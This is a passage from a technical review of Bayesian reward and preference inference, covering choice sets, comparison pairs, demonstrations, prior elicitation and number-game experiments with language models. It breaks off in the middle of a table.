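The likelihood 1/m is correct only if the learner has the right list of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper bag. The shopper had only one option in view, so the purchase has a probability of 1 under every explanation and the learner should conclude nothing from it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both bags will instead treat the purchase as evidence that they like flashy packaging. If the shopper reliably picks what they value most, the likelihood is 1 under "likes flashy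 packaging", 1/2 under "doesn't care" and almost zero under "wants the cheaper one".

Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that inferred a person's goals from the route they took through a small grid, but was wrong about which routes the person could have taken. In most runs, this error did not affect how well the robot then performed. The worst results came when the robot's and the person's lists of possible routes each contained routes the other lacked, and the best route was only on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that the person had rejected a route they had never considered, and in extreme cases it inferred the opposite of what was true.

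A menu can also include unlisted options, such as buying nothing. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, came across this when they fitted a version of the choice formula to the experiment with preschoolers and boxes of toys. A puppet took five red discs from a box, and the children then picked which of three toys it liked. On average, they picked the red disc 1.67 times out of 2 when red discs made up 18% of the box, 1.29 times at 50% and 0.96 times at 100%.

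The last figure is higher than the 0.67 that guessing among three toys would give, which is what a box of identical toys should produce, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The model matched the children better when it included the possibility that the puppet would do something other than take a toy. The same reasoning suggests that buying a shop's only product is evidence that the customer likes it, as long as they could have left without buying it.

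### Pairs that a designer wrote

A comparison is a menu with two options, so the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Each option's score is β times its value under a given explanation.

The designer of the data usually chooses which two options appear without knowing what this user values. The probability of the pair is then the same under every explanation, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, as the market researcher's question did. Only the probability of the choice given the pair remains, and |h| does not appear in it.

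Suppose a data set contains ten pairs, each with a cheap American cheese and an expensive imported one, and the user always chooses the cheap American cheese. These are *ambiguous pairs*, because the candidate explanations "cheap", "American", "cheap and American" and "cheap, but only for cheese" all predict the same choice. If each explanation predicts the choices with the same probability p, they all have a likelihood of p to the power 10, so their relative odds depend only on their priors. Adding more ambiguous pairs would not change those odds.

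The tie is exact only when both explanations imply equally strong preferences. For a user who values cheapness and American origin separately and adds the two together, the cheeses differ in value by 2, compared with 1 for a user who cares only about cheapness. With β = 2, the probability of each choice is 0.98 for the first user and 0.88 for the second, so ten such choices are about 3 times as probable under the first explanation. This advantage comes from the stronger preference, not from how many products each explanation allows.

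When two features explain a user's choices equally well, training methods that give each feature a weight can split the weight between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model in which an option's value is the weighted sum of its features, with a penalty on the squares of the weights. The penalty acts as a prior that favours small weights. If "cheap" and "American" always occur together, the choices determine only the sum of their weights, and the penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal. The fitted model then gives even odds between a cheap import and an expensive American cheese, so it favours neither explanation.

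An explanation can also make no prediction about a pair, because under it the user values both options equally. It then gives either choice a probability of 1/2. If another explanation predicts ten such choices with near certainty, those choices are about 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely under that explanation. If it predicts each choice with a probability of 0.88, the factor is about 290.

An explanation that covers fewer products can lose to one that covers more. Suppose "cheap" covers 40 products, "cheap and American" covers 10, and the user picks the cheaper of two imported cheeses ten times. "Cheap" predicts all ten choices, but "cheap and American" excludes both cheeses in every pair, so it gives each choice a probability of 1/2. After ten choices, the likelihood of "cheap and American" is lower than that of "cheap" by a factor of up to 1,024.

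The penalty is milder with comparisons than with a list of purchases, where a single cheap imported cheese would rule out "cheap and American". A purchase shows that the product is acceptable, but a comparison shows only that it is better than the alternative. An explanation is penalized more for a wrong prediction than for making none. With β = 2, an explanation that predicts the other option gives the user's choice a probability of 0.12. This is why *conflict pairs*, on which the explanations predict different choices, are useful to a designer.

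### Demonstrations

Fine-tuning on demonstrations rewards a model for the probability it gives to each recorded response, so Tenenbaum's argument applies to one prompt at a time. If A_h(x) is the set of responses that explanation h allows for prompt x, and every allowed response is equally likely, then

$$P(\text{responses} \mid \text{prompts}, h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|A_h(x_i)|}$$

The size principle applies again here, but a hypothesis's size depends only on the possible responses to the given prompt. A prompt that asks for a cheese recommendation limits the choice to cheeses, as the cheese counter does. Six of the shop's cheeses are cheap and four of those are also American, so each demonstration that recommends one of the four favours "cheap and American" over "cheap" by 1.5 to 1. After ten such demonstrations, the factor is about 58. Ten purchases chosen freely from the whole shop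 would have given a factor of 4 to the power 10, or about a million.

Real responses are longer than the name of a cheese, which makes the size principle strongly favor explanations that include accidental habits. If every demonstration happens to mention the price in its first sentence, "recommends cheap cheese and opens with the price" allows far fewer texts than "recommends cheap cheese". Each demonstration therefore makes the narrower explanation more probable relative to the broader one, whether or not the developer cares where the price appears. Only a low prior for such habits, or demonstrations that vary them, counteracts this.

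The formula describes which explanation the training objective favours, but training might not find that explanation, because fine-tuning changes a network's weights in small steps and does not compare a list of explanations. Finding out how closely actual models follow the objective requires experiments.

Developers usually leave the prompts out of the objective, so the model learns to predict the response given the prompt, but not that the prompt would be about cheese. A user's thrift might apply to cheese alone or to everything. For any prompt about cheese, both explanations allow the same responses, so their likelihoods are equal however many demonstrations there are. Demonstrations about cheese therefore cannot show whether the user is thrifty about anything else.

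A *discriminative* learner models only the response, while a *generative* learner also models where the prompts come from. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) connects this difference to an old puzzle about how children learn which sentences are ungrammatical without being told. Only a generative learner has reason to treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it. Similarly, a generative learner might treat the absence of prompts about pasta in a data set as evidence about what explains the user's choices.

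### Narrow in size and narrow in scope

The size principle favours explanations that are narrow in size. It gives no general support to explanations that are narrow in scope, and with some data it counts against them.

In the shop, thrift about cheese alone allows 94 products and general thrift allows 40. If a user freely buys five cheap cheeses from the whole shop, each purchase favours general thrift by 94/40, or 2.35 to 1, and all five together favour it by about 72 to 1. The size principle here supports the explanation with the wider scope. "Buys only cheap cheese", which sounds much like thrift about cheese, allows just 6 products, so the same five purchases favour it over general thrift even more strongly.

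When all the preference pairs and demonstrations are about cheese, general thrift and thrift only about cheese predict them equally well. If the user also takes the cheaper option in ten pairs of other groceries, the likelihood of general thrift rises by a factor of up to 1,024 relative to cheese-only thrift, which gives each option in those pairs a probability of one half. Cheese-only thrift can gain on general thrift if the user ignores price when choosing other products. A model that learns cheese-only thrift from cheese choices alone must have had a prior that favored it, or must have inferred something from the fact that all the examples were about cheese.

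The second possibility depends on why all the examples were about cheese. Hayes and colleagues told 100 students about 20 small birds from an unexplored island, all with "plaxium blood", and asked which other animals had it. Some students learned that scientists had only had time to sample small birds, and the others learned that the scientists had included only animals that tested positive for plaxium blood. The second group had more reason to think that other animals lacked it, since any animal with plaxium blood could have been in the sample. In all four experiments in the paper, people extended the property less widely when the animals had been selected because they had it.

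A developer who set out to write conversations about cheese is like the scientists who only had time for small birds, so the lack of other groceries in the data is no evidence about the user. In a log of every time the user chose by price, the lack of other groceries is evidence. Twelve of the shop's 100 products are cheeses, so if thrift applied to everything and the occasions were spread evenly across products, only 12% of the entries would be about cheese. If the log contains only cheese entries, each one favours "only for cheese" by about 8 to 1. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* reports that adults learning simple syntax likewise treated missing sentences as evidence only when the way the sentences arose justified it.

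### When the learner assumes that someone is teaching

A learner may also believe that the designer picked the examples in order to convey a value, as a helpful teacher shows several breeds to convey "dog". Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the standard model of such a teacher, who chooses data d according to how strongly they would lead a learner to the intended explanation h:

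$$T(d \mid h) \propto L(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

T is the probability that the teacher picks d, and L is the probability that the learner would then give to h. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over everything the teacher could pick makes the probabilities add up to 1. α (alpha) measures how strongly the teacher favors convincing examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at very high values the teacher almost always picks the most convincing example. A learner who expects such a teacher uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

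The formula depends on a learner's beliefs, which depend in turn on a teacher, so the calculation needs a starting point. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) describes Shafto and colleagues' suggestion to start with a teacher that picks at random from all the examples consistent with the concept. This is strong sampling, so the likelihood again depends on the concept's size.

None of this work is about cheese, but it can be applied to preference pairs once we know which pairs a teacher would use. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with a cheap and an expensive version of a product, and 12 of them are about cheese. A designer who wants to teach general thrift can use any of the 100, while one who wants to teach thrift only for cheese, and who uses only pairs that this value explains, can use just those 12. If both pick at random, the probability of picking a given cheese pair is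 1/100 for the general designer and 1/12 for the cheese designer, so that pair favours "only for cheese" by 8.3 to 1.

If the designer anticipates this conclusion, with α = 1 and equal priors for the two explanations, then a designer teaching general thrift would mostly avoid cheese pairs, because they point the learner to the wrong explanation. The probability of any given cheese pair drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 830, while for a designer teaching thrift about cheese it stays at 1 in 12. A single cheese pair now favours "only for cheese" by about 69 to 1. Without the teaching assumption, the same pair would favour neither explanation. The assumption penalises explanations with a wide scope, because size here means the number of pairs an explanation could account for.

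If the designer wrote about cheese only because it was convenient, the learner is badly wrong. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) similarly warns that a mislabelled example could be especially harmful to a learner who expects teachers to be helpful.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: to assume teaching when there is none, or to overlook teaching when it is there. They call a person literal if they simply pursue their goal, and a learner literal if it expects this. They proved an ordering for any situation in which the person and the learner want the same outcome. Let U be how well the two do together, with the person named first and the learner second:

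$$U(\text{teaches}, \text{expects teaching}) \ge U(\text{teaches}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{expects teaching})$$

The first and last steps hold because each learner responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because, with a literal learner, a person who teaches does at least as well as a person who doesn't. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching therefore gives the worst of the four results, or ties for worst.

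Milli and Dragan tested this on routes from one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, in which 60 people moved across a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules, and the learner had to infer the right one from a person's route. Some participants just played for points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they tended to visit several safe colours or loop across safe tiles. As the theorem predicts, a learner designed to interpret routes as teaching did worse on routes from people who were just playing than a literal learner did on routes from people who were teaching.

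The theorem also implies that a learner that expects teaching should do best with people who teach. In the data, it did slightly worse with them than the literal learner, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70.0% of the participants asked to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching dropped to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the learner that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal learner. Other differences between real teachers and the model must explain the rest.

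They also show that a model of a person can predict behaviour more accurately and still be worse for working out the person's goals, because it may be more accurate only about behaviour that is equally common under every goal.

When building preference data, it is safer to choose examples that would inform a literal learner, one that ignores why the examples were chosen. Ho and colleagues found that a standard algorithm of this kind still learned better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly uses a teacher that selects informative comparisons and demonstrations, while keeping the form that Jeon and colleagues use for the likelihood of each choice. Bradley-Terry training is also literal, because its formula has no term for why the designer picked a pair. A language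 model that reads the examples in its prompt is not restricted in this way and could draw conclusions from how they were selected.

The table gives the predicted effects for each format, assuming that the examples fit the explanations and that the learner knows how the examples arose. In the menu row, k is the number of options on the menu.

| Data | Likelihood of one example | Effect of a smaller size | Effect of a narrower scope |
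|---|---|---|---|
| Items the user picked freely | 1/\|h\| | Gains with every item | Loses if it accepts everything outside its scope |
| Items someone else picked and the user accepted | Equal for all explanations that fit | None | None |
| Choice from a menu | 1/m if m options satisfy the explanation, 1/k if it has no preference | Gains only if fewer options on the menu satisfy it | None within its scope, usually loses outside it |
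| Pairs a designer wrote | p if it predicts the choice, 1/2 if it makes no prediction | None, and loses where it makes no prediction | None within its scope, loses outside it |
| Demonstrations, with prompts not predicted | 1 divided by the number of responses allowed for that prompt | Gains if it allows fewer responses to that prompt | None within its scope, usually loses outside it |
| Pairs the learner believes someone chose to teach | The teacher formula | Gains if fewer pairs could illustrate it | Gains if all the pairs fall within its scope |

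## Listing the candidate explanations and estimating their priors

When several explanations predict the same choices equally well, the learner's conclusion depends on its priors and on which explanations it considers. The example of the shop with a hundred products supplied both, but someone working with real choices has to list the explanations and estimate their priors. Researchers use the word "prior" for several quantities that can differ widely, so it helps to decide first which one to estimate.

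### Three things called a prior

A prior can mean how common a value is among users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method that learns this kind of prior from earlier users, including which preferences tend to go together, before questioning a new user.

A prior can also mean how often an explanation occurs in the text a model was trained on. People write about some motives far more than others. For example, few shoppers explain that they are being thrifty, because thrift is so ordinary, while buying American has campaigns and slogans. Finally, a prior can mean how easily a model's weights can express an explanation, which matters when training changes those weights.

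The first two can differ widely. Suppose 80% of a shop's customers care only about price and 20% only about American origin, but 70% of the texts that explain such purchases mention origin and 30% mention price. After ten examples of a customer choosing a cheap American cheese over an expensive import, a model that takes its priors from text still assigns "American" a probability of 0.70, because both explanations predict these choices equally well.

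Now the customer chooses between a cheap import and an expensive American cheese. With β = 2, the probability of taking the import is 0.88 for a customer who cares about price and 0.12 for one who cares about origin. The model predicts a probability of 0.30 × 0.88 + 0.70 × 0.12, or 0.35, but 73% of such customers would take the import. If the model has to recommend one cheese, it recommends the American one to everybody, which suits one customer in five.

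Adding ambiguous pairs would not correct this error, but a single conflict pair usually would. If the customer takes the cheap import, the odds of "price" rise by a factor of 7.4, from 3:7 to about 3:1.

### From choices to named reasons

A standard Bradley-Terry model has no reason to prefer class size to alphabetical order as an explanation for the student who chose Brown over Penn State. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that language models do much better when asked to explain a choice in words, because they reliably name reasons that make sense for the kind of choice in question. Their method collects such reasons and makes the statistical model choose among them. It has five stages:

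1. Draw 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. The measure of similarity is an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that a neural network computes from an option's description.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons to choose each side. Each reason has to be a short, general taste, such as valuing historical authenticity, that could apply to other options too.
3. Have the language model merge these 1,000 or so reasons into about 50 themes, and then condense the themes into 10 or 15 *dimensions*. Each dimension is a single quality that an option can have more or less of, with a name and a description of both ends.
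4. Have the language model compare options on each dimension, with about 30 comparisons per option. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, and the method keeps only the consistent verdicts. A Bradley-Terry model turns them into scores.
5. For each dimension, find the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores.

The preference model then needs only 10 or 15 weights per person, instead of 4,096. It picks the weights θ that minimise

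$$-\sum_{t} \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the person's choices. The second pulls every weight towards zero. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, a set of weights based on the person's corrections. If there are no corrections, μ is zero. In Bayesian terms, any taste that the listed dimensions can't represent has a prior of zero. The λ penalty treats the listed dimensions alike, and the corrections then favour some of them over others.

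Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the method on moral dilemmas, films, wines and answers from language models. The dimensions for films include emotional depth, humour and suspense, and those for dilemmas include privacy and respect for tradition. The dimensions captured 15 to 17% of the variation between options in the first three domains, but 6% for language model answers, where they also overlapped more with one another. Language model answers are the closest of the four domains to the data that developers train on, and the experiments with people did not include them.

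### Testing the dimensions and the edits

In one preregistered experiment, 450 participants chose between two actions in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 chose between two films. Each participant made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the rest.

A third of the participants only made choices. The ten named dimensions predicted 8.1 percentage points more of their choices about dilemmas, and 6.8 points more of their choices about films, than ten random directions in the same embedding did.

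Principal component analysis, which uses the ten directions along which the options vary most, is a harder baseline to beat than random directions. The named dimensions did better than principal component analysis on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, any sensible way of reducing 4,096 numbers to ten seems to give most of the gain, and the advantage of the named dimensions is that people can read and correct them.

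The other participants corrected statements about themselves. After each choice they saw three, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could move it along a five-step scale. At the end, participants in both groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their edits and one from a model that used only their choices.

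| Experiment | Kind of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy gain, original settings (points) | Preference for the edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Five-step scale | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five-step scale | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

With tuned settings, the edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where participants kept or removed statements about films, the edits did not improve prediction, but participants clearly preferred the edited summary.

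The tuned figures understate the gap between approval and accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned μ and λ after the experiment and tested the new settings on participants whose data they had not used for tuning. But people had judged summaries made with the original settings, under which the edits produced a statistically reliable gain only for keeping or removing statements about dilemmas. People still preferred the edited summaries in all four cases, perhaps because those summaries repeated what they had just told the model. A user's approval of a list of inferred values is therefore weak evidence that the list is right.

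The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and they helped less as it saw more. A good prior should have this effect.

### Estimating priors from people's judgments

The ten dimensions start out equal, but a designer may have good grounds for thinking that one explanation is more plausible than another. One way to put numbers on this is to ask people what they would predict and work backwards to the priors that would produce those predictions. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, does this with a model in which a language model proposes explanations in English and Bayes' rule weighs them. If a share r of people think that a new item fits the examples, and the model gives this a probability p, the fitting procedure picks the prior that maximises

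$$\sum \big[\, r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

over all the items people judged. This makes p as close to r as possible, and nobody has to explain their reasoning.

For the cheese, a designer could show judges the ten ambiguous pairs and ask whether this customer would take the cheap import or the expensive American cheese. If 73% say the import, the implied prior for "price" is (0.73 − 0.12)/(0.88 − 0.12), or 0.80. This treats the share of judges as a probability, so the estimate would be far too high if every judge thought "price" only slightly more likely and 100% therefore said the import.

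Ellis tested fitted priors on people's judgments in the number game and on data from an experiment in which 1,596 people learned rules about coloured shapes. On the shapes data, the model with a fitted prior explained 81% of the variation in people's answers. Ellis also tried an unfitted prior, the probability that a language model gives to the sentence stating the rule. It fitted much worse because it depended heavily on the rule's wording rather than its meaning. Priors taken from text generally have this problem, because how often a sentence appears is not the same as how often people act for the reason it expresses.

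The shape data came from Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman's *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). For their own prior, they built each rule from parts such as "blue", "circle", "and" and "not". A rule's prior is the product of its parts' probabilities, so longer rules tend to have lower priors. They estimated the parts' probabilities from the mistakes people made while learning 108 concepts.

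A cruder version needs no data on people. It counts the symbols in the shortest statement of an explanation, its *description length* L(h), and halves the prior for each one:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-L(h)}$$

The explanation "cheap" takes one symbol and "cheap and American" takes three, so "cheap" has 4 times the prior probability. But 4 times as many products in the shop fit "cheap", so one freely chosen purchase that fits both explanations makes them equally probable.

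The count depends on the vocabulary. Piantadosi and colleagues give the example of "red or square, but not both". With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest statement is "(red or square) and not (red and square)", which takes four connectives. In a language with a word for "one or the other but not both", it takes one. Similarly, if a shop has a "budget American" label, "cheap and American" becomes as short as "cheap". Piantadosi and colleagues compared vocabularies by how well they fitted people's answers, and a rich set of connectives fitted better than a minimal one.

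### Asking a language model for its priors

A designer with no users to survey can ask a language model what users are like. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) had a model estimate how each user would trade one thing against another, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. It converted the answers into the weights of a choice model and tested the weights on seven sets of choices, with 100 users held out from each.

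These priors predicted a user's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior centred on zero, before the model had seen any of them. The two largest gains are inflated because the zero-centred prior did worse than guessing on those data sets.

Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many real users a designer would have to survey to predict choices as well as the language model's prior. They scored predictions by log-loss, which penalises a method for giving a low probability to what the user chose. On this measure, the prior was worth a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. With 25 people or more, the survey's estimate of the average user was as good or better on every data set.

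A prior taken from text can mislead, as it did in one comparison where buyers in the United States and three Chinese cities answered the same questionnaire about new cars. For the Americans, the language model's prior had a log-loss of 0.989, against 1.101 for the zero-centred prior (lower is better). For the Chinese buyers, its log-loss was 1.150 against 1.100, worse than having no information. This pattern would arise if the text described American car buyers better than Chinese ones, but the comparison doesn't establish that as the cause. Leaving out the Chinese buyers' personal details lowered the language model's log-loss to 1.077, which suggests that the model drew some wrong conclusions from facts such as age and income.

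The model's answers were also a poor guide to how sure it should be. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range, they had to widen it about 16 times before the learner could adapt to a user's choices as fast as it did with a standard wide prior. Asking eight times and measuring the spread of the answers also gave a prior that was far too narrow. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so their spread is a poor measure of how much users differ.

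*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asks for probabilities for a whole list of travel destinations at once, which avoids repeated questions. It examines whether the answers are reproducible, but reproducible answers could still differ from real travellers' preferences.

The prior a model states may differ from the one it uses to make predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes checking this by collecting the model's predictions, finding the formula that best reproduces them, and comparing that formula with the stated prior.

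### Sampling priors through a chain of questions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, infer the prior from a chain of predictions instead. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again with that age, repeating this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains.

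This works if the model draws each answer at random from its posterior. Suppose the answers h in one round already follow the prior. New data d drawn from those answers, followed by new answers h′ drawn from the posterior, then follow the prior too:

$$\sum_{d}\sum_{h} P(h)\,P(d \mid h)\,P(h' \mid d) = \sum_{d} P(d)\,P(h' \mid d) = P(h')$$

The shop example shows how the chain settles at the priors. Suppose the only explanations are "cheap" and "American", with priors of 2/3 and 1/3. If the current answer is "cheap", a random cheap product is also American 10 times in 40. Given such a product, the model answers "American" with a probability of 0.44, so the chain switches in 11% of rounds. From "American", it switches back in 22% of rounds. Switches in both directions are equally common when "cheap" is the answer twice as often as "American", which matches the priors.

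Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors with those that earlier experiments had found in people. The most common values matched for all six everyday quantities they tested. The priors differed in shape for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's prior was closer to the truth, so human judgments are not always the better standard. The priors recovered from GPT-4 predicted its judgments about causes slightly better than a uniform prior did on three of four measures.

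The method fails if the model always gives the single best answer. In the shop, such a model would answer "cheap" to every product that is both cheap and American. Once a chain reached "cheap", it would stay there. After 12 rounds almost every chain would be at "cheap", and the estimated prior would be nearly 1 instead of 2/3.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found this kind of problem in an experiment with coins. Zhu and Griffiths's chains had suggested that GPT-4 expects most coins to land almost always heads or almost always tails. Cui and Yu showed that a model with no such belief could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it had just seen, because once ten flips all come up heads, it predicts heads from then on.

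They test whether the chains recover a true prior by starting them from different values, since a true prior shouldn't depend on the starting value. They tried six models on the coin task, and GPT-4o mini clearly failed. Three others reached the same distribution from every starting value, and it was not concentrated at the extremes. All the models passed on the life expectancy task.

The test can miss a wrong prior. The shop's chain would end at "cheap" from either starting point, so it would pass even though it implies the wrong prior. Asking about the same product many times would reveal the error, because a model that samples from its posterior should answer "American" 44% of the time.

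### Missing explanations

The film descriptions in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment named the director and the leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions covers directors or actors. Someone who picks films for a favourite actor will still get a profile, which will describe the qualities that actor's films tend to share.

In a clearer case from Ellis, people quickly learned to pick out the shapes in the majority colour. A rival model with 28 hand-picked logical building blocks could not express this rule. Ellis's model could, because its explanations are written in English, and it correctly predicted that people would learn the rule within two rounds of examples.

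Posteriors don't reveal such a gap, since they add up to 1 even if every explanation on the list is wrong. A designer can address this by adding a catch-all, "something else", which gives each option in a pair a probability of 1/2. Suppose it has a prior of 0.05, and the listed explanations all predict only five of a user's ten choices correctly, at β = 2. The posterior of "something else" is then about 0.80, a sign that the designer should look for new explanations. In *HyperTrace* (2026), the learner does this search itself. It keeps five written explanations of a user's preferences, revises or replaces them during the conversation, and reweights them by how well they predict what the user selects.

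### Near-duplicates

Lists written by language models tend to contain the same reason in several wordings. Suppose "price" has a probability of 0.6 and "American" has 0.4, but the list has three entries for price, "cheap", "inexpensive" and "good value", with 0.2 each. A learner that picks the most probable entry will pick "American". Giving every entry an equal prior causes the opposite error, because price then gets a total of 0.75.

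Ellis removes repeated proposals, and Piantadosi and colleagues add up the probabilities of logically equivalent rules when they report what their model has learned. *HyperTrace* groups explanations whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8, and Wojtowicz and colleagues instruct their language model to merge aggressively.

Merging preferences because their wording is similar is risky, however. "Prefers cheap things" and "prefers cheap cheese" predict the same choices among cheeses, but only the first predicts choices among other products. Merging them would remove the distinction the designer may most need to test. It is safer to merge two explanations only if they predict the same choices everywhere the model will be used.

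### Priors inherited from the labelling model

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, one language model proposes the reasons, merges them and scores the options, so its assumptions affect every stage. They acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect the model's biases, and they did not check the lists against an independent list.

In the list for moral dilemmas, for example, one dimension is "moral integrity", and the description of its low end includes someone who puts outcomes before ethical consistency. A participant who judges actions by their consequences, a respectable position in moral philosophy, would be described as having little concern for integrity. That interpretation of the participant's choices would come from the labelling model.

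Trying several labelling models catches some of these problems. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated part of their test with seven other models, and most predicted users' choices about as accurately as the original. But one of the seven, Gemma-3-12B, stated implausibly large amounts of money and had worse log-loss than the zero-centred prior for Swiss travel and American cars. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text can share the same mistaken assumptions about users. Choices from even a few dozen real users provide a check that does not depend on that text.

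## Which explanation a model adopts from examples in its prompt

Given the size and prior probability of each candidate explanation, Bayes' rule determines what an ideal learner would conclude from a set of choices. A language model that reads the same choices in its prompt may conclude something else. Researchers can check this directly with the number game, because they can count the numbers each rule allows and hundreds of people have played it. Experiments with flight bookings test whether models can infer preferences.

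### Numbers and cities

Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current systems. The examples came from a collection of judgments by 606 people. From it, they used the 146 groups of one to four numbers that fit at least two of 33 mathematical properties. They also built a version with 500 well-known cities, 181 groups of cities and 18 explanations, such as "in Africa" or "a capital city". This version has no human judgments for comparison.

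After each group, the model answered yes or no to a series of other items. To find out which explanation the answers matched, Padmanabhan and colleagues computed an F1 score for each one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of items that the model accepts and that fit the explanation. FP is the number that the model accepts but that don't fit, and FN is the number that fit but that the model rejects. Suppose the examples are 2, 16 and 4. A model that accepts exactly the seven powers of two has an F1 of 1 with "powers of two". If it accepts all 50 even numbers, it misses 1, the only odd power of two, and its F1 is 12/57, or 0.21. If it accepts everything, its F1 is 0.13. A model that rejects everything would agree with "powers of two" on 93 of the 100 numbers but have an F1 of 0, so F1 is a better measure here than the share of matching answers.

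A learner that follows the size principle should match the smallest fitting explanation more closely as it sees more examples. People did this, but the models, given only the task, mostly did no better than a program that answers at random or always says yes. More examples rarely helped the models, though GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four.

The models also differed greatly in how often they answered yes. The table gives the percentages for the number game. "Worked answers" means the prompt contained two solved examples with reasons, and "properties listed" means the prompt described every number, including the one in question.

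| Who answered | Task only | Worked answers | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | | |
| Bayesian model | 12% | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |

Llama-3-8B accepted far too much and GPT-3.5 accepted almost nothing, so a shared tendency to over-accept doesn't explain the missing size effect. Results also differed between games for the same model. When given the task alone, GPT-4o accepted 34% of the numbers in one game but 85% of the cities in the other.

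### Listing the properties of each example

An inability to recognize the properties does not explain these results. When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked directly whether particular numbers were even, prime and so on, GPT-4o's answers had an average F1 of 0.98. All five models scored at least 0.81 on similar questions about cities, but they showed no clear size effect for cities either.

GPT-4o matched people closely when the prompt listed the properties. For example, the numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53 fit both "odd" and "ends in 3". There are 50 odd numbers and 10 that end in 3, so the size principle favours "ends in 3" by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. People strongly favoured it, and so did GPT-4o when the prompt listed the properties, but not when the prompt gave only the task. The other models improved less consistently. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved more on cities than on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B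 showed no clear pattern.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models lacked access to the candidate explanations. On this account, the list of properties makes the missing explanations available to the models.

The list also allows an easier method, in which a model could accept a number only if it has every property that the examples share, without estimating the size of anything. After 93 alone, this method accepts only the multiples of 3 that end in 3, which are 3, 33, 63 and 93, and its F1 with "ends in 3" is 0.57. After all four examples, "multiple of 3" is no longer a shared property, so the method accepts all ten numbers that end in 3 and its F1 rises to 1. The size principle also predicts a rising F1, so a rise doesn't show which of the two a model is using.

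### A model that did not generalise from one example

Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. They used all 255 groups in the collection and asked about each number from 1 to 100 ten times. After a single example, such as 15, o1-mini accepted little except 15 itself, while people also accepted nearby numbers and other multiples of five. With more examples o1-mini began to generalise, and with four its answers were about as close to a Bayesian model's as people's were.

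The Bayesian model allowed both rules and ranges of consecutive numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the share of prior probability assigned to rules, and the best fit was 0.9 for people's answers and 1.0 for o1-mini's. A share of 1.0 leaves no prior probability for ranges, so "between 10 and 20" would have zero probability even after a run of neighbouring numbers.

They then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which mattered. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predicted and actual answers, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible match).

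| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
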